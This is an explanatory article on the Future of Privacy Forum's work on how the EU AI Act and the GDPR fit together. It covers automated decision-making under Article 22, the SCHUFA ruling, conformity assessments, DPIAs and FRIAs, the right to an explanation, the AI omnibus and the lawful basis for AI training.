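# The Future of Privacy Forum on how the EU AI Act and the GDPR fit together

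## The two laws, the Future of Privacy Forum, and its work on automated decisions before 2024

Two laws govern most uses of artificial intelligence in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers the processing of personal data, meaning nearly anything an organisation can do with information about an identifiable person. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Many systems fall under both laws. For example, a bank that uses software to score loan applicants processes their personal data, and the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that studies privacy law, has written about this overlap since the AI Act was a draft. Much of its early work on the subject grew out of a study of automated decisions, which the GDPR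 restricted years before the AI Act existed.

### What each law regulates

The GDPR makes the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data, responsible for that processing. A controller needs one of six lawful bases, such as consent or a contract, to process the data. It must also treat people fairly, keep the data accurate, collect no more than its purpose requires, and be able to prove that it does all this. The people whose data it processes have rights against it, including a right to see what it holds on them.

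The AI Act regulates AI systems and their uses. It bans a short list of practices and allows high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, only under strict requirements. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The "deployer", which uses the system professionally, has fewer duties. *EU Digital Laws* (2026), published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, classed the AI Act as product safety regulation with a concern for individual rights, and the GDPR as a law that enshrines fundamental rights directly.

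Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, the Act does not affect the GDPR, so neither law yields to the other. A system that processes personal data must therefore always comply with the GDPR, and the GDPR's own definition determines who the controller is, as the International Trademark Association explained in *How the EU AI Act Supplements GDPR*. Compliance with one law is no defence under the other. A paper from the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, raised the case of a system that complies with the AI Act but violates data protection principles, or the other way round. Some governments also feared that a company could face sanctions under both laws for a single action.

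The roles in the two laws do not match either. FPF's November 2022 blog post *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* maps one set onto the other. During development, the provider is probably the controller if it builds the system with personal data. It is probably also the controller when it tests a system for bias or monitors it after sale, where the AI Act itself may oblige it to process data. Once the system is in use, the deployer (the draft said "user") generally becomes the controller. The provider may then be only a "processor", which handles data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions, for instance when it maintains the software.

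So the bank in the example has light duties under the AI Act and heavy ones under the GDPR, and it needs information from the software company to fulfil them. FPF left open whether a provider might be a joint controller with its customers because it sets a system's intended purpose and input data, even if it never sees their data.

### Who the Future of Privacy Forum is

Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) in 2008. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists offices in Washington, Brussels and Singapore and describes FPF as a "membership-focused" charity that acts as "a public voice for balanced, technology-optimistic policy". The Brussels team works with companies, civil society groups and the data protection authorities (DPAs), the independent national regulators that enforce the GDPR.

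Companies provide part of the Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) funding. According to its membership page, a seat on the advisory board costs $25,000, and members at the top level pay $100,000 or more and receive visits and strategic guidance from FPF's leaders. Only start-ups and non-profits can join for $10,000. The annual report also lists grants from the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, and support from the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative for work on young people and education. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation* show revenue of $9.12 million and expenses of $13.2 million in 2023. When FPF opened a centre for AI in 2024, the centre's leadership council included people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, as well as academics and a member of the Italian DPA.

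FPF maintains that none of this directs its work. "We are not the policy voice of any group of companies," the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) wrote in a fact sheet, adding that it keeps complete control over the content of its reports. In Europe it goes further and claims to be "an independent voice, maintaining neutrality in any discourse" at the start of the symposium report *Understanding the EU Data Strategy Architecture* (Marcu and Michelakaki, 2024). That claim is hard to reconcile with "technology-optimistic", which is a position. But several of FPF's 2022 proposals on the AI Act would have added duties for companies that sell AI systems, which one would not expect from an organization that spoke for them.

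A bigger difficulty in assessing FPF's work is that much of it is private. On its AI Act resource page, FPF lists its public blogs and guides and says that members receive "regular in-depth analyses" of legal developments. Companies in its European Council, a separate membership group, also have a say in its EU activities, according to *FPF’s presence in Europe*. Some meetings are closed as well. The programme for the *FPF Inaugural EU Privacy Leadership Forum*, scheduled for March 2026 in Brussels, restricted attendance to senior executives from member companies. The listed speakers included an official from the Commission's AI Office and one from the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national DPAs agree on common interpretations. The public record is therefore incomplete, and probably less detailed than the private work.

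### How Article 22 works

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decision-making (ADM). It applies only to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

Most of the argument is over the word "solely". A decision still counts as solely automated if the human involved only rubber-stamps the output. According to *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*, a set of slides by Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022) on their study for FPF, regulators and courts look at the chain of approval, whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome, and whether staff have been trained on what to weigh besides the algorithm's recommendation.

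A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. The EDPB's guidance refers to effects on people's behaviour or choices, prolonged or permanent impacts, and exclusion or discrimination. Enforcers assess each case individually, considering how sensitive the data are and whether the decision causes someone to lose income.

When a decision meets all these conditions, the controller may take it only under one of three exceptions:

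- The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent, which takes something more formal than ordinary consent, such as a signed statement.

A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain the protections. Decisions based on special category data, such as health or ethnicity, also need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, though in 2025 the courts were still working out how far that right extends. An exception under Article 22 is of little use where the AI Act bans the practice, a conflict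 FPF took up in 2026.

### The 2022 study

Earlier versions of Article 22 appeared in a French law of the late 1970s and in the EU's 1995 data protection directive, but authorities rarely enforced them. Cases became more common after 2018. In May 2022, Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) published "Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR: Practical Cases from Courts and Data Protection Authorities". According to FPF's announcement, *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, the report covered more than 70 cases from 18 European Economic Area countries, the UK and the EU's own data protection supervisor.

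Only nineteen of these "cases" were court rulings. The other fifty or so were enforcement decisions, opinions and general guidance from regulators. According to the study's introduction, reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?*, the two researchers gathered publicly available documents up to April 2022 and filled in the facts from press releases, annual reports and news stories. The collection is good evidence of how enforcers reason, but it cannot show how often they act or how many unlawful systems nobody challenged.

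The main finding was that people had won protection from automated systems under other parts of the GDPR even where Article 22 did not apply. In France and Sweden, schools had tried live facial recognition to control entry and record attendance. The authorities found this unlawful without considering Article 22, because the schools had no lawful basis and the technology was neither necessary nor proportionate. The Dutch DPA used the principle of fairness against a government system for detecting benefit fraud, which had taken into account whether parents claiming childcare benefits held dual nationality. In nearly every case where a DPA found a system unlawful, it ordered measures beyond a fine, such as stopping the practice or deleting the data.

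Other cases involved gig work. The Italian DPA fined the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho for failing to verify the accuracy of the automated decisions they used to manage riders, although Article 22 does not explicitly require this. In Amsterdam, drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The district court considered the sensitivity of the data, how lasting the effects were, their influence on the drivers' conduct and the money at stake. The study's coverage of the case ends there. On appeal, judges found that several of the companies' practices did amount to automated decision-making, including assigning rides, calculating prices and scoring drivers for the probability of fraud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*. The study had described the threshold of Article 22 as high, and the appeal suggests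 that it was falling.

### Lessons for the draft AI Act

FPF's November 2022 post drew on these cases to advise the lawmakers then amending the AI Act. Its most useful point was that high-risk systems would not necessarily escape Article 22 just because the draft required providers to build in features that let a human supervise them. The provider supplies these features, but whether anyone uses them properly depends on the deployer. FPF cited a Portuguese university that monitored students' exams with proctoring software. People there had the final say, but that alone did not take the decisions outside Article 22, since reviewers also need clear instructions or training on when to follow the software. FPF suggested that the Act require deployers to give their reviewers this guidance.

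Other proposals would have changed how duties were divided between providers and deployers. FPF thought lawmakers could require deployers to check data quality and accuracy, as the Italian DPA had in effect already done. It also suggested a general duty for providers to help their customers comply with the GDPR, including for systems that were not high-risk. FPF observed that the draft's list of high-risk uses largely matched those already litigated but omitted some, including systems that recommend or moderate content online and commercial emotion recognition. Future GDPR cases could show where to extend the list.

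FPF also argued that the AI Act could fill gaps in redress under the GDPR. Outside Article 22, a controller does not have to provide human intervention or let people contest an AI-assisted decision. The GDPR's right to a judicial remedy helps only if someone has breached the GDPR, and an AI system can harm people without using personal data. The argument is sound but incomplete, because FPF offered no draft provision and did not say who would hear complaints.

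FPF presented the same ideas on 9 November 2022 in Brussels, at a closed roundtable with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society. Michelakaki recorded the discussion in *The GDPR and the AI Act Interplay*, mostly without naming the speakers. The opinions were the participants', not FPF's, and they conflicted. Industry representatives thought it made no practical sense to read the AI Act from a data protection point of view. Some participants wanted a right to complain to a regulator and to bring class actions. A few preferred open principles like the GDPR's to the AI Act's closed list of high-risk uses, while others warned that self-assessment would favour large companies with the lawyers to exploit it. Participants also disagreed on whether DPAs should be the main enforcers.

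### SCHUFA

On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR for the first time, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the result to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data. It told her the score and outlined the method but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

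The judges in the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) disagreed, reading "decision" broadly enough to include a score. According to the German court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was poor, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant. Calculating it is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, applicants would lack protection, because the agency, having made no decision, would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally lacks the information to explain it. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

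The Court's ruling supported some of FPF's analysis. FPF's study had reported that DPAs already treated Article 22 as a prohibition, and the Court read it the same way. FPF's warning about human oversight also looks stronger, since having a loan officer make the final decision no longer keeps the score outside Article 22.

FPF's account of what counts as a decision has held up less well. In 2022 it wrote that courts and DPAs had generally not considered "predictions and recommendations" to be fully automated decisions. That was a fair report of the cases to date, but in SCHUFA the court held that producing a credit score, which is a prediction, can itself be an automated decision. FPF's account of roles also needs correcting. It thought that a supplier, once its system was in use, would more likely be a processor than a controller, though it left open whether supplier and customer might be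 joint controllers. After SCHUFA, Article 22 reaches companies that generate scores for others, as the law firm Bristows pointed out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* FPF's account still fits a vendor whose software a bank runs on its own customers' data, but not a company that runs the model itself, on data it controls, and sells the results.

The judgment also narrowed the gap in redress, independently of the AI Act, because people can now turn to the company that produced the score. It did not help people harmed by systems that use no personal data. The judges also did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for it to count as an automated decision, so a bank that rejects half of its low scorers could still argue that it does not rely on the score heavily enough.

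The AI Act passed in March 2024, and parts of it resemble what FPF had suggested. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Some people also gained a right to an explanation, though Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) describes it as more limited than the GDPR's. The Act omits the general duty for providers to help customers with the GDPR. Others had pressed for similar changes, so it is impossible to say how much FPF contributed.

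The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) claimed no credit in its *FPF Statement on the adoption of the EU AI Act*, which did not mention redress. In the statement, FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, welcomed a definition of AI systems compatible with the one proposed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. He expected a "long and complicated road" to making the Act work in practice, and promised particular attention to how it would interact with data protection law.

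## 2024 to 2025: impact assessments and the right to an explanation

After the AI Act passed, companies that already complied with the GDPR had to work out how much more they needed to do. Both laws require organisations to assess risks in advance, but the duty falls on different companies and the assessments cover different questions. FPF had started comparing these assessments while the Act was still a draft. In 2024 and 2025 it discussed them again at its annual symposium in Brussels, along with the Act's new right to an explanation.

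### Three assessments

The provider of a high-risk AI system must carry out a conformity assessment before selling the system or putting it into service. The procedure comes from EU product safety law, which also requires it for machinery and medical devices. The provider checks the system against seven requirements in the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

Under the GDPR, the controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In it, the controller examines the risk and decides on safeguards. If the risk stays high despite the safeguards, the controller must consult the DPA, which can forbid the processing.

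The AI Act added a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), in which deployers must consider how their own use of an AI system could harm people. The requirement applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance.

| | Conformity assessment | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Article 43 AI Act | Article 35 GDPR | Article 27 AI Act |
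| Who owes it | Provider | Controller | Some deployers |
| Trigger | A high-risk system, with or without personal data | Processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk | Use of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), except critical infrastructure |
| Timing | Before sale or first use; again after a substantial modification | Before processing; review when the risk changes | Before first use; update when the facts change |
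| Content | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and security | Description of the processing, its necessity and proportionality, risks, safeguards | Purpose, duration and frequency of use, people affected, risks of harm, human oversight, plans in case of harm |
| Rights covered | Health, safety and fundamental rights, through risk management | All rights and freedoms that the data processing may affect | All fundamental rights that use of the system may affect |
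| Recipient | Provider's own files, open to authorities for ten years; an outside assessor in some cases | DPA, but only if a high risk remains | Market surveillance authority |

Under Article 27(4) of the AI Act, if a deployer has already met some of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) duties through a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. This will happen often. Pandit and Rintamäki (2024), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, reported that 22 of the 25 uses in Annex III also require a DPIA, and that the other three may require one under certain conditions.

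### FPF's comparison and the OneTrust guide

FPF's *Introduction to the Conformity Assessment under the draft EU AI Act* compared the conformity assessment with the GDPR's DPIA in 2022, when the draft Act contained no FRIA. According to the paper, one difference is who decides that an assessment is necessary. A controller judges whether its processing is risky enough for a DPIA, with some help from lists that the DPAs publish. A provider has no such discretion, because the AI Act specifies which systems are high-risk. In a DPIA, the controller also has to find the risks and choose the remedies, whereas in a conformity assessment the provider confirms that it has applied remedies the lawmakers chose.

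FPF expected different companies to carry out the two assessments in most cases, since the customer who uses a system is usually the controller. It suggested that the customer could draw on the provider's work, for example on data quality and cybersecurity, for its own DPIA. This might fill a gap in the GDPR, which places few duties on a company that makes software but does not decide how to use the data. The final Act partly supports this approach. Article 26(9) requires deployers to use the information that comes with a high-risk system when they carry out a DPIA. But that information consists of instructions for use, and the full technical file is for the authorities, so customers see less of the provider's assessment than FPF's suggestion implied.

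In November 2023 FPF published a practical guide to conformity assessments with OneTrust, a company that sells compliance software, including tools for managing AI risk. OneTrust gains if companies conclude that they need to document all this carefully, though the guide mentions its products only in a company profile on the last page. Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025), in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*, updated it in April 2025 to match the final law. They set out four steps:

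1. Find out whether the duty applies. The system must count as AI and as high-risk, and the organisation must be its provider.
2. Settle the timing. The assessment comes before the system reaches the market, and a new one follows any substantial modification.
3. Decide who performs it. Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. Biometric systems need an independent "notified body" unless the provider has fully applied the official technical standards, and AI in regulated products follows the procedure for those products.
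4. Check the system against the seven requirements, and keep monitoring it after sale.

The guide warns that a deployer becomes the provider, and so becomes responsible for the conformity assessment, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose. Serban and colleagues also point out that the provider of a system that processes personal data must state in the declaration of conformity that the system complies with the GDPR. A provider therefore cannot leave data protection entirely to deployers.

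The guide could mislead banks and employers about which systems are high-risk. It explains that an Annex III system escapes the high-risk category if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it omits that an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. FPF has also published little on the FRIA. Its public list of its work on the AI Act, last updated in April 2026, has no title on the subject.

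### What counts as a risk

All three assessments depend on some idea of risk, and a panel at the Brussels Privacy Symposium in October 2024 showed how unsettled that idea was. *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2024* (Marcu, Rovilos and Şerban, 2024) records the discussion. The opinions are the speakers' own, not FPF's. One speaker came from Microsoft, which also sponsored the event.

Niels van Dijk, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said that neither the courts nor official guidelines had defined "risks to rights", even though several DPAs had explained how to assess them. He also thought that focusing on harm was too narrow, because fundamental rights exist partly to limit concentrations of power. On that view, a lender that scores every applicant accurately could still raise a problem of power that a list of harms would miss.

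Lorelien Hoet of Microsoft was more satisfied with the DPIA. Companies do not publish these documents, but she said they had become more robust as regulators took an interest in them. She gave the example of Snap, where the UK regulator's scrutiny of a DPIA pushed the company to consider the effects on its users. This is better evidence for supervision than for self-assessment, because the improvement required a regulator. The FRIA may have an advantage here because deployers must submit the results to the authority, but only if the authority reads them.

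Maryant Fernández Pérez of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, objected that the FRIA leaves out areas that matter to consumers. She was also wary of letting companies prove respect for fundamental rights by following technical standards, because the bodies that write standards do not exist to serve consumers. Laura Caroli, who had advised the European Parliament during the negotiations, said that the negotiators included more experts in product safety than in fundamental rights, and that the other parties at first rejected the FRIA altogether. She was glad that it had survived for some of the most sensitive uses, including those by public authorities, banks and insurers. The FRIA's supporters seem to have accepted a narrow scope to get it passed. For example, a private employer that screens job applicants with AI will normally need a DPIA but no FRIA.

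Later that day Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, called "risk" a false friend, a word that looks the same in two languages but differs in meaning. Under the GDPR an organisation assesses the risks of its own data processing, while the AI Act covers the harm an AI system could do. A company whose software is not on the Act's high-risk list may therefore still need a DPIA.

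### A bank and its scoring software

Suppose a bank buys credit-scoring software and runs it on its own customers' data. The software company is the provider and carries out the conformity assessment. It can do this without an outside assessor because credit scoring is not a biometric use. If it trained the model on personal data, it may also have had to carry out a DPIA for the development stage.

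The bank must carry out its own DPIA, because it evaluates people automatically to decide on their loans and the GDPR specifically requires a DPIA for this kind of processing. The instructions for use should give the bank the software's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The bank cannot determine from them whether its lending is fair, because that also depends on the cut-off score it chooses and how freely it lets loan officers depart from that score.

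Although the bank is a private company, it must also carry out a FRIA, because Article 27 specifically covers credit scoring. A good DPIA will supply much of the material, including the purpose, the people concerned and the safeguards. As Pandit and Rintamäki observe, the "rights and freedoms" in the GDPR include all fundamental rights, so the bank should already have considered discrimination as well as privacy. It must add how long and how often it will use the system, how its staff will oversee it, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how customers can complain. It should also consider people whose data it does not process, such as an applicant's family. The bank then sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

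If the bank later retrains the model on its own loan records, it could become the provider and have to carry out a conformity assessment. That depends on whether retraining is a substantial change that the software company had not planned for in the original assessment.

Updates from the software company cause a different problem. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) discussed it using the example of recruitment software in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament. The provider must reassess a system that it has materially changed, but they thought it unclear whether the customer must then redo its own DPIA and FRIA for a change that it did not make and may not understand. However, Article 27(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to update a FRIA that they consider out of date, and the GDPR requires a review of the DPIA when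 the risk changes. In practice, the bank may not know that the software has changed, so it needs a contract that obliges the software company to tell it.

### The argument over duplication

Gloria González Fuster, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, complained at FPF's October 2025 symposium that the DPIA and the FRIA impose duplicate obligations, which could make compliance needlessly cumbersome, according to FPF's report on the event. Graux and colleagues reached much the same conclusion that month, writing that the two assessments' differences in scope, supervision and procedure create "duplication and uncertainty".

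This overstates the law. The two assessments overlap only when the AI system uses personal data and the deployer is also the controller. Article 27(4) covers that case, so the bank does not have to assess the same risk twice. The FRIA has something to add because its scope is different, so that difference is not a sign of duplication.

The complaint is stronger in practice. As Pandit and Rintamäki noted, the Act does not explain which parts of a DPIA count towards a FRIA. An organisation can reuse a DPIA in its FRIA, but the GDPR has no matching rule for an organisation that did the FRIA first. The bank may also have to answer to two authorities, and could get two opinions on the same risk.

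Much will depend on the FRIA questionnaire, including an automated tool, that the Act requires the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, to produce. Pandit and Rintamäki worked out how such a tool could take information from a finished DPIA or help an organisation do both assessments together. Graux and colleagues wanted regulators to issue joint guidance and to recognise assessments done under the other law. Either approach would help the bank more than abolishing the FRIA, because without it the bank would have the same risks to consider and less reason to look beyond its own data.

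### The right to an explanation

González Fuster made a similar complaint about the right to an explanation. She thought the lawmakers had tried to clarify how the AI Act's version relates to the GDPR but made the matter more complicated.

The GDPR's version of the right to an explanation, in Article 15(1)(h), is a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. Lawyers long disagreed over whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The EU's Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation,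 but it may be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the outcome. A company that pleads trade secrecy must give the information to the DPA or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. This requirement affects credit agencies such as SCHUFA, which had pleaded trade secrecy.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, again except for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Serban and colleagues pointed out that a good explanation also depends on the provider, because a deployer will struggle to explain a system that the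 provider did not design to be interpretable.

Each right covers cases that the other may miss. The GDPR right applies to automated decisions whether or not the AI Act lists the use as high-risk, but the Court's ruling concerned decisions without real human involvement. Article 86 can apply even when a person has real involvement in the decision or no personal data is used. However, it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

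If the bank's software rejects an applicant automatically, the bank owes the explanation that the Court described. If a loan officer considers the score before refusing the loan, the applicant may have to rely on Article 86. The bank would be wise to prepare one explanation that meets both requirements, since it may otherwise have to argue about how much the officer contributed to the decision.

FPF held workshops on this subject at both symposiums. The published report on the 2024 event gives only the workshop's title and leaders. Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University led the 2025 discussion. Participants expected the scope of Article 86 to depend on future court cases and on changes to the high-risk list. They described the article as the Act's only individual right, but Article 85 also provides a right to complain to a market surveillance authority.

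Their more serious criticism was that Article 86 has no real connection to a right to contest the decision, which could make it "powerful but powerless". If a loan officer weighs the score and then rejects an applicant, the applicant can get an explanation, but neither law lets them contest the refusal, so the gap that FPF pointed out in 2022 remains. For consumer loans, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to ask for a review when the lender has used automated processing. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives job applicants an equivalent right.

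### What the AI omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the "AI omnibus", a law meant to make the Act simpler to apply. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists a grace period for one duty that would affect the bank directly, telling people that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. The omnibus does not delay anything in the GDPR, so the bank needs its DPIA now and must already explain its automated decisions.

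In *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS described the main changes as new deadlines, clearer powers for supervisors and mechanisms for legal clarity. That list includes neither the FRIA nor Article 86, which suggests that neither changed in substance. Some parts of conformity assessment did change. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), more small companies can now use a simplified quality management system. The recitals also clarify that AI in a regulated product follows that product's assessment procedure even if the AI's use is listed in Annex III.

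The amendment most useful to the bank concerns sensitive data, such as ethnicity, which the bank might need to find out whether its scoring discriminates. The original Act addressed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Deployers may now also process such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under the same safeguards. FPF had argued in 2022 that the draft Act would bring such checks within the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, whereas Graux and colleagues maintained that the final Act created no independent legal basis for them. The recitals state that the Act did create one.

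## October 2025 to December 2026: the lawful basis for AI training and the push to simplify

Except for bias correction, the AI Act does not supply the lawful basis that the GDPR requires for most uses of personal data in building an AI system, so developers have to find one in the GDPR. Most rely on legitimate interests. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write this into the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. A year later, that part of the package was still under negotiation.

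### Why training needs a lawful basis

Collecting personal data and training a model on it both count as processing, so the controller needs one of the GDPR's six lawful bases for each. The AI Act does not provide a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically states otherwise (Recital 63). A software company can therefore document its training data as the Act requires and pass its conformity assessment without having a lawful basis for using the data.

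Most of the six lawful bases are hard to apply to AI training. A company that copies text from millions of websites cannot ask everyone mentioned there for consent, and it has no contract with them. A bank has a contract with its borrowers, but it doesn't need to train a model on their records to lend them money. The law rarely requires private companies to train a model. That usually leaves legitimate interests as the lawful basis.

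### The three-step test

The Irish DPA, which supervises many of the large technology companies, asked the EDPB for a common view. The Board answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024. It confirmed that legitimate interests can cover both developing and using an AI model, provided that the controller passes a three-step test. Suppose a software company wants to train a credit-scoring model on old loan records:

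1. **The interest.** It must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. More accurate credit scores would probably qualify. Collecting records in case they turn out to be useful would not.
2. **Necessity.** The company must need the personal data, with no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. If it could build an equally good model from fewer records, or from synthetic ones, it fails here.
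3. **The balance.** The borrowers' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. The Board considers the kind of data, the consequences for people and what they could reasonably expect. Someone who gave a bank payslips to get a mortgage may not expect another company to train software on them.

A company that would fail the third step can try to shift the balance with extra safeguards. For instance, it could wait between collecting the data and training on it, and let people opt out in the meantime without giving a reason. The safeguards must go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so telling people about the training is not enough.

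The opinion also covers models that developers have trained unlawfully. A DPA can order the developer to erase the data or, in serious cases, the model. If personal data remain in the model, the breach can also affect the developer's customers. The Board assumes that personal data remain unless the likelihood of extracting any is insignificant. A bank that buys the scoring software should therefore check how the developer obtained its training data.

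This is useful but far from complete. The Board did not judge any particular model and left the balancing to each national DPA. It also set aside sensitive data and the question of whether a company may reuse data collected for another purpose. Both issues matter a great deal in practice, and the loan records in the example raise them.

### The panel on the AI Act and the GDPR

In October 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) held a panel in Brussels called "Between a Rock (AI Act) and A Hard Place (GDPR)?". FPF's report on the event records the speakers' views, not FPF's.

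Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Université Grenoble Alpes, praised the EDPB for not using the AI Act as an excuse to impose harsher data protection rules on developers. He argued that the AI Act has its own risk levels and duties, while the GDPR deals with the risks of processing data. Merging the two, he said, would badly harm innovation. He is right about the legal duties, but the risks are harder to separate. Credit scoring is high-risk under the AI Act because a bad score can shut people out of loans, and the same consequence counts against the developer in the third step of the GDPR's test.

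Christakis also complained that the opinion had not ended the differences between countries. He described the French DPA as pragmatic and the Dutch one as very restrictive. According to him, the Dutch DPA would require a company to retrain its model every time someone asked it to erase their data, even though a filter that blocks the data from the model's output could also work well. If his account is accurate, the difference is expensive for a company that sells one model throughout the EU, because it would have to meet the strictest reading or build a separate version.

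Lorelien Hoet of Microsoft was more optimistic. She saw companies and regulators converging on a set of acceptable safeguards:

- notice and a way to opt out
- reasonable deadlines
- scrubbing personal data from the training set
- output filters
- "red team" testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave

She acknowledged that regulators had not officially endorsed these measures. Hoet also thought the meaning of data minimisation was changing. She said it used to mean less data, but AI needs data that are accurate, complete and representative. Representative data can make a model fairer, but the second step of the test still applies, and a developer has to explain why it needs each category of personal data.

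Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, a digital rights group, drew a stricter lesson from the Italian DPA's investigation of OpenAI. She said a developer must identify its lawful basis before it starts processing. She also objected to companies claiming that it is technically impossible to erase or correct data when people ask them to. In her view, trying hard to comply is not enough because the GDPR protects a fundamental right.

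Her disagreement with Christakis was smaller than it first looked. Later in the discussion she said that DPAs should focus on safeguards rather than rigid obligations like retraining a model. Both of them would apparently accept a filter in some cases. They left open whether a filter fulfils a person's right to erasure or is only the best substitute available, which matters if the filter fails.

### Sensitive data

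A developer that passes the three-step test can still break the law if its data include special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Anyone who trains a model on text from the open web will collect some of this data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing it unless one of the article's own exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and other data together in bulk and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

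Others seek out sensitive data, like a bank that needs its applicants' ethnicity to check its scoring for discrimination. Speakers at FPF's 2024 symposium discussed data as both a shield and a sword. Ethnicity records are an example, since they can expose discrimination but could also be used to discriminate.

Under Article 10(5) of the original AI Act, providers could use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They had to restrict access, withhold the data from other companies, delete them once they had corrected the bias, and record why they had needed them. Through Article 4a, the AI omnibus extended this permission to deployers. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) explained that the article also covers systems that are not high-risk. An online shop could now use sensitive data to check whether its pricing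 software charges some ethnic groups more.

CERRE, a Brussels think tank, supported the change because bias also occurs outside the high-risk list. That is a good reason, but many more companies may then hold data they would be safer without. Much depends on how narrowly DPAs interpret the condition that the processing be strictly necessary. Article 4a permits only work on bias, so it does not help developers whose web data contain sensitive information by accident.

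### Calls to simplify

At the same symposium in October 2025, the Commission gave little sign of how much it was about to propose. Ana Gallego, who headed its justice department, called the GDPR the cornerstone of EU privacy law and promised that its core principles would not change. She said any simplification had to be evidence-based and should address practical problems rather than alter the law. The one concrete proposal she described would exempt organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of their data processing, unless the processing posed a high risk.

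Her colleague Olivier Micol told a panel that the debate had moved from rewriting the GDPR to applying it better. Asked about narrow amendments, he said two recent developments were already making the law easier to apply. The EDPB had confirmed that legitimate interests could cover AI training, and the Court of Justice had clarified that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name, are not always personal data. Five weeks later the Commission proposed legislation on both points.

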